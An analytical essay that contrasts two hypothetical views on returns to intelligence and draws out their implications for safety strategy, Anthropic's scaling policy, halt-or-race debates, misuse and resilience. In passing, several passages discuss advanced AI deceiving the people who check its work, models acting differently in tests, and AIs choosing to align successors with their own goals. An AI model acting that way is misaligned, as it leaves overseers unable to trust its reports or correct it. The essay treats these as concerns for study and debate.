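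If returns to intelligence are steep, safety researchers have to solve problems that today's models can't cause. An engineer can check a human-level AI's design for a chemical plant in a few weeks. If the design relies on chemistry that nobody knows, the engineer has to trust the AI or build the plant and see what happens, and hiring more engineers won't help. Mathematicians could accept a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis because they know exactly what it has to prove, but nobody can write an equally exact statement of what it means for a chemical plant to be safe. Researchers would also need to keep an AI's goals the same while it redesigns itself many times in a few months.

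Yudkowsky and Soares expect powerful AI to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei objects that this is a vague conceptual argument with hidden assumptions. Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations from the text they learn from, and don't single-mindedly pursue one goal. This is good evidence about current models, but if Steep is right, the systems that matter most will be very different. Amodei also accepts that models can behave differently in tests than elsewhere.

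### Who does the alignment research

Under Level, people can plan to give much of the remaining alignment work to human-level AI. They could check the results, and they would have about two years to do it.

Faster research doesn't by itself make AI safer. If a company spends a fifth of its effort on safety and AI makes all of its research ten times as fast, each new model gets as much safety research as before, but people have a tenth as long to notice problems. To do better, the company has to move AI researchers from capabilities to safety.

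Safety research may also be harder to automate than capabilities research. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports an early test of whether AI agents can do open-ended research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Much alignment research is also open-ended, whereas a lot of capabilities research has scores that an AI can try to raise. AI might therefore speed up capabilities research, and the dangers it brings, more than safety research.

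Steep faces a further difficulty, because an AI good enough to work out how to control a superintelligence may also be good enough to deceive the people checking its work. Steep would want to use AI that is clever enough to help but too weak to overpower its developers, and such AI may exist for only a few weeks.

Readers of Zvi's review of *The Adolescence of Technology* disagree about whether AIs would themselves slow down AI development. One expects a country of geniuses to go straight into full recursive self-improvement. Another replies that AIs clearly smarter than people would see that a much smarter successor endangers them too, and would wait until they knew how to align it. That is plausible if the AIs believe in large returns to intelligence and get to make the decision. But they would align the successor with their own goals, which helps people only if those goals are already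 good.

### Halt, or get there first?

A belief in large returns can lead to opposite plans. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt before anyone builds superintelligence. Others who fear superintelligence just as much conclude that a developer they trust must build it first.

In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) uses "Plan A" for a global halt, hopefully lasting decades, while people work on alignment or on making humans more intelligent. Plan C applies if nobody can arrange this. The most safety-minded companies would try to get as far ahead as possible, stop just before superintelligence, and "burn the lead" on alignment research with the help of their very advanced AI. They would release a superintelligence just before a less careful rival would. Alexander prefers Plan A but opposes SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), under which safety-minded companies would stop now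 whatever their rivals do. He thinks this would give up Plan C for at most an infinitesimal increase in the chance of Plan A.

An example with made-up numbers shows when a careful company should stop racing to build superintelligence. Suppose things go well 90 percent of the time if the world halts, 50 percent if the careful company builds superintelligence first, and 30 percent if a careless one does. If the careful company races, there is a 5 percent chance of a halt, and otherwise it has an even chance of beating the careless one. Things then go well 42.5 percent of the time. If the careful company stops, the careless one wins unless there is a halt, so stopping is better only if it raises the chance of a halt from 5 percent to more than about 21 percent.

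But competition also makes everyone hurry. If hurrying lowers the careful company's chance of success to 45 percent and the careless one's to 25 percent, the threshold falls to 13 percent. Level's estimate of the chance that things go well would be above 90 percent in every case, so neither a halt nor a victory would be worth much to it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replies to Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly trying to dominate everyone else, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys speed up to gain more room to act before the bad guys catch up. Soares doesn't claim to know whether it is right to build something so dangerous because others would build it worse. But he argues in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026) that anyone who does so has an even greater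 responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances that force the choice.

Plan C also needs a long enough lead. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) argues that Anthropic is in practice following a plan like this and will probably have less than a month to spend on alignment. Amodei thinks an extra "year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. If both are right, no company can get enough time from its lead alone, and the leading companies would have to slow down together.

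Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he wants a "race to the top", in which a successful company's responsible practices attract good staff and put pressure on its rivals to copy them. He rejects the description of his strategy as a race to build safe AI first. He admits that his approach works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. For Level, a lead is valuable mostly for this influence and for revenue. Coming second would be a large loss from which the company could recover, whereas for Steep there might never be another chance.

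Amodei thinks it matters which countries lead, and writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. Such a lead could matter even if returns to intelligence fall off above the level of human genius, because obedient AI workers would already give a state great power.

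### The promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy setting out the safeguards it would need at each level of AI capability. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe it as including a commitment to pause. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic had pledged to stop training an AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The company dropped this pledge in February 2026.

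Anthropic (2026) explained that the thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Governments had also done less than the company had hoped, and it might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND that calls protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

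The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires the company to publish nonbinding safety goals and a report on risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the old policy bound the company against later temptation. They had told the commenter to hold Anthropic to it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every AI company's safety promises worthless.

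Either belief about returns could have led to this decision. Steep might drop the pledge because it feared that a rival would build superintelligence during the pause, and Level because a pause would cost money and delay useful products for little benefit. But Anthropic's point about unclear thresholds is much weaker if Steep is right. If danger rises sharply past a threshold, not knowing exactly where the threshold lies is a reason to stop early, whereas a developer can continue despite that uncertainty if danger rises gradually.

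According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic warned in June that recursive self-improvement could arrive within two years and called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. Days earlier, it had reportedly filed confidentially for its share sale. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He proposed laws, including speed limits, to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

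As a first step, Anthropic promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better AI. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei's plan was like slowing to 50. He now thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison, and he wants AI development to stop.

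Häggström assumes that six more generations of models would complete the process. Six waiting periods would add at most 84 days, and less if the company makes good use of older models while it waits. Adding 84 days would lengthen Steep's timeline from seven months to just under ten. The waiting period is far shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would help, though he presents it as a small experiment.

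### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say the company warns that self-improving AI could concentrate power and escape human control while racing to build it first. They also accuse it of using safety branding to attract investors and staff, quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that it is "not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also say Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage.

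The signatories disagree about superintelligence. Soares expects it to kill everyone, the psychologist Steven Pinker has long dismissed such fears, and Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. They can agree because one company's power would be a problem even if returns to intelligence were small. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center, says that although they disagree about almost everything else, they all fear a company that has convinced itself its power is good for everyone.

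An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) answered that the company was showing that careful development can succeed commercially, and that it remained true to its vision. Amodei had defended the company at greater length in October, in reply to another critic. He listed decisions that had lost it money or political favour, including support for a California safety law, strict filters against biological weapons and a delay to its model Mythos. He said the changes to the scaling policy were necessary for flexibility.

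Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions had significant downsides, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. His overall judgement depends on how hard AI safety is. He writes that Anthropic is great if its methods can solve the problems, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that. Level would probably judge Anthropic more favourably. Steep would care less about how responsible Anthropic is compared with its rivals, because being the best of them might not be enough.

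### Misalignment, misuse and concentration of power

Level would give misuse and the concentration of power a larger share of its effort than Steep would, because both can be disastrous even without large returns to intelligence. Amodei's concern about bioweapons and authoritarian governments fits this pattern, although he also takes misalignment seriously.

Effort should go where it reduces risk the most, which may not be the largest risk. Suppose Steep puts the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment at 20 percent and from misuse at 4 percent. If 100 more researchers could remove either a twentieth of the misalignment risk or a third of the misuse risk, they would reduce the risk of catastrophe more by working on misuse (by 1.3 percentage points rather than 1). So if its alignment researchers are stuck, Steep should switch to working on misuse, even though it fears misalignment more.

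If returns are large, solving alignment also makes concentration of power more dangerous, because an obedient superintelligence would give its owner enormous power. Plan C puts the trusted developer in this position. Steep would need to decide in advance who could give the AI orders and who could overrule them.

Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their November 2026 restatement with Bommasani, they expect AI to improve quickly and transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on capabilities. They call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central, with alignment as only one of many measures. Because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, they don't want to rely on aligning every model or keeping the best ones from people who would misuse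 them. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better protected against criminals, hostile states and misaligned AI.

Resilience suits Level's view very well. It is less adequate if Steep is right, because people can't prepare well for attacks they can't imagine. But even then, people would first have to survive earlier, weaker systems, and resilience would help with those.

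Kapoor and colleagues criticise AI company leaders for assuming that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck, and cite the prediction of a century's progress in a few years as an example. This is unfair to Amodei, who made that prediction in an essay that discusses bottlenecks at length and uses them to explain why progress won't be even faster.

They also want to remove some bottlenecks, for instance by finding out what prevents researchers from replacing some drug tests with computer simulations. This would bring cures sooner, but Level feels safe partly because institutions are slow. A country that automates its laboratories and approves new factories quickly benefits more from intelligence, but a hostile AI or a dictator could also do more with it.

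### Planning for the costlier mistake

Neither company can be sure what the curve looks like. Someone who thinks Steep is probably wrong might still adopt its plans, reasoning that preparing for large returns that never come wastes time and money, while failing to prepare for real ones could kill everyone.

However, delaying AI to prepare for it could lead to many deaths. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent half of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 30 million more deaths, or nearly 0.4 percent of the 8 billion people alive. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that Steep is right, and that in that case a one-year delay would lower the risk of extinction by 5 percentage points. The expected reduction is 0.5 points, slightly more than the 0.4 percent who would die because of the delay, so the delay is just worth it. A 20-year halt would mean 600 million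 more deaths, or 7.5 percent. To be worth it at the same odds, the halt would have to lower the risk by 75 points if Steep is right. People who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone can accept that trade, as can those who give great weight to future generations, but many others would not.

A halt could do other kinds of harm. Supporters of one proposed treaty admit that it would create some routes to authoritarian power, give up America's lead and risk exposing secrets to inspectors, though they consider the present course more dangerous. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures meant to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies or governments, for example, would concentrate power. Amodei argues in *The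 Adolescence of Technology* that a willingness to take any action, however extreme, leads to a backlash. He prefers limited rules until there is stronger evidence of danger, though stricter ones may eventually be necessary.

I think a more basic problem with the argument from the worse mistake is that it can't be used to choose between a halt and a race, since both plans assume large returns. A company that races as a precaution increases the danger if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody can control the result. If Level is right, the company gains little by racing and gives people less time to deal with misuse. The argument does justify spending a good deal on keeping options open.

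Some measures are worth taking on either view. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which would help expose ordinary negligence and verify a slowdown. The think tank IFP recommends that the United States and China develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. The recommendation follows the July 2026 petition by employees of leading AI companies.

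These preparations would cost far less than a halt, but they take time. Governments would have two years after human-level AI arrived to finish them on Level's timeline, but only seven months on Steep's. Seven months is very little time to negotiate a treaty and train its inspectors, so governments would have to do most of the work before anyone knew which company was right.
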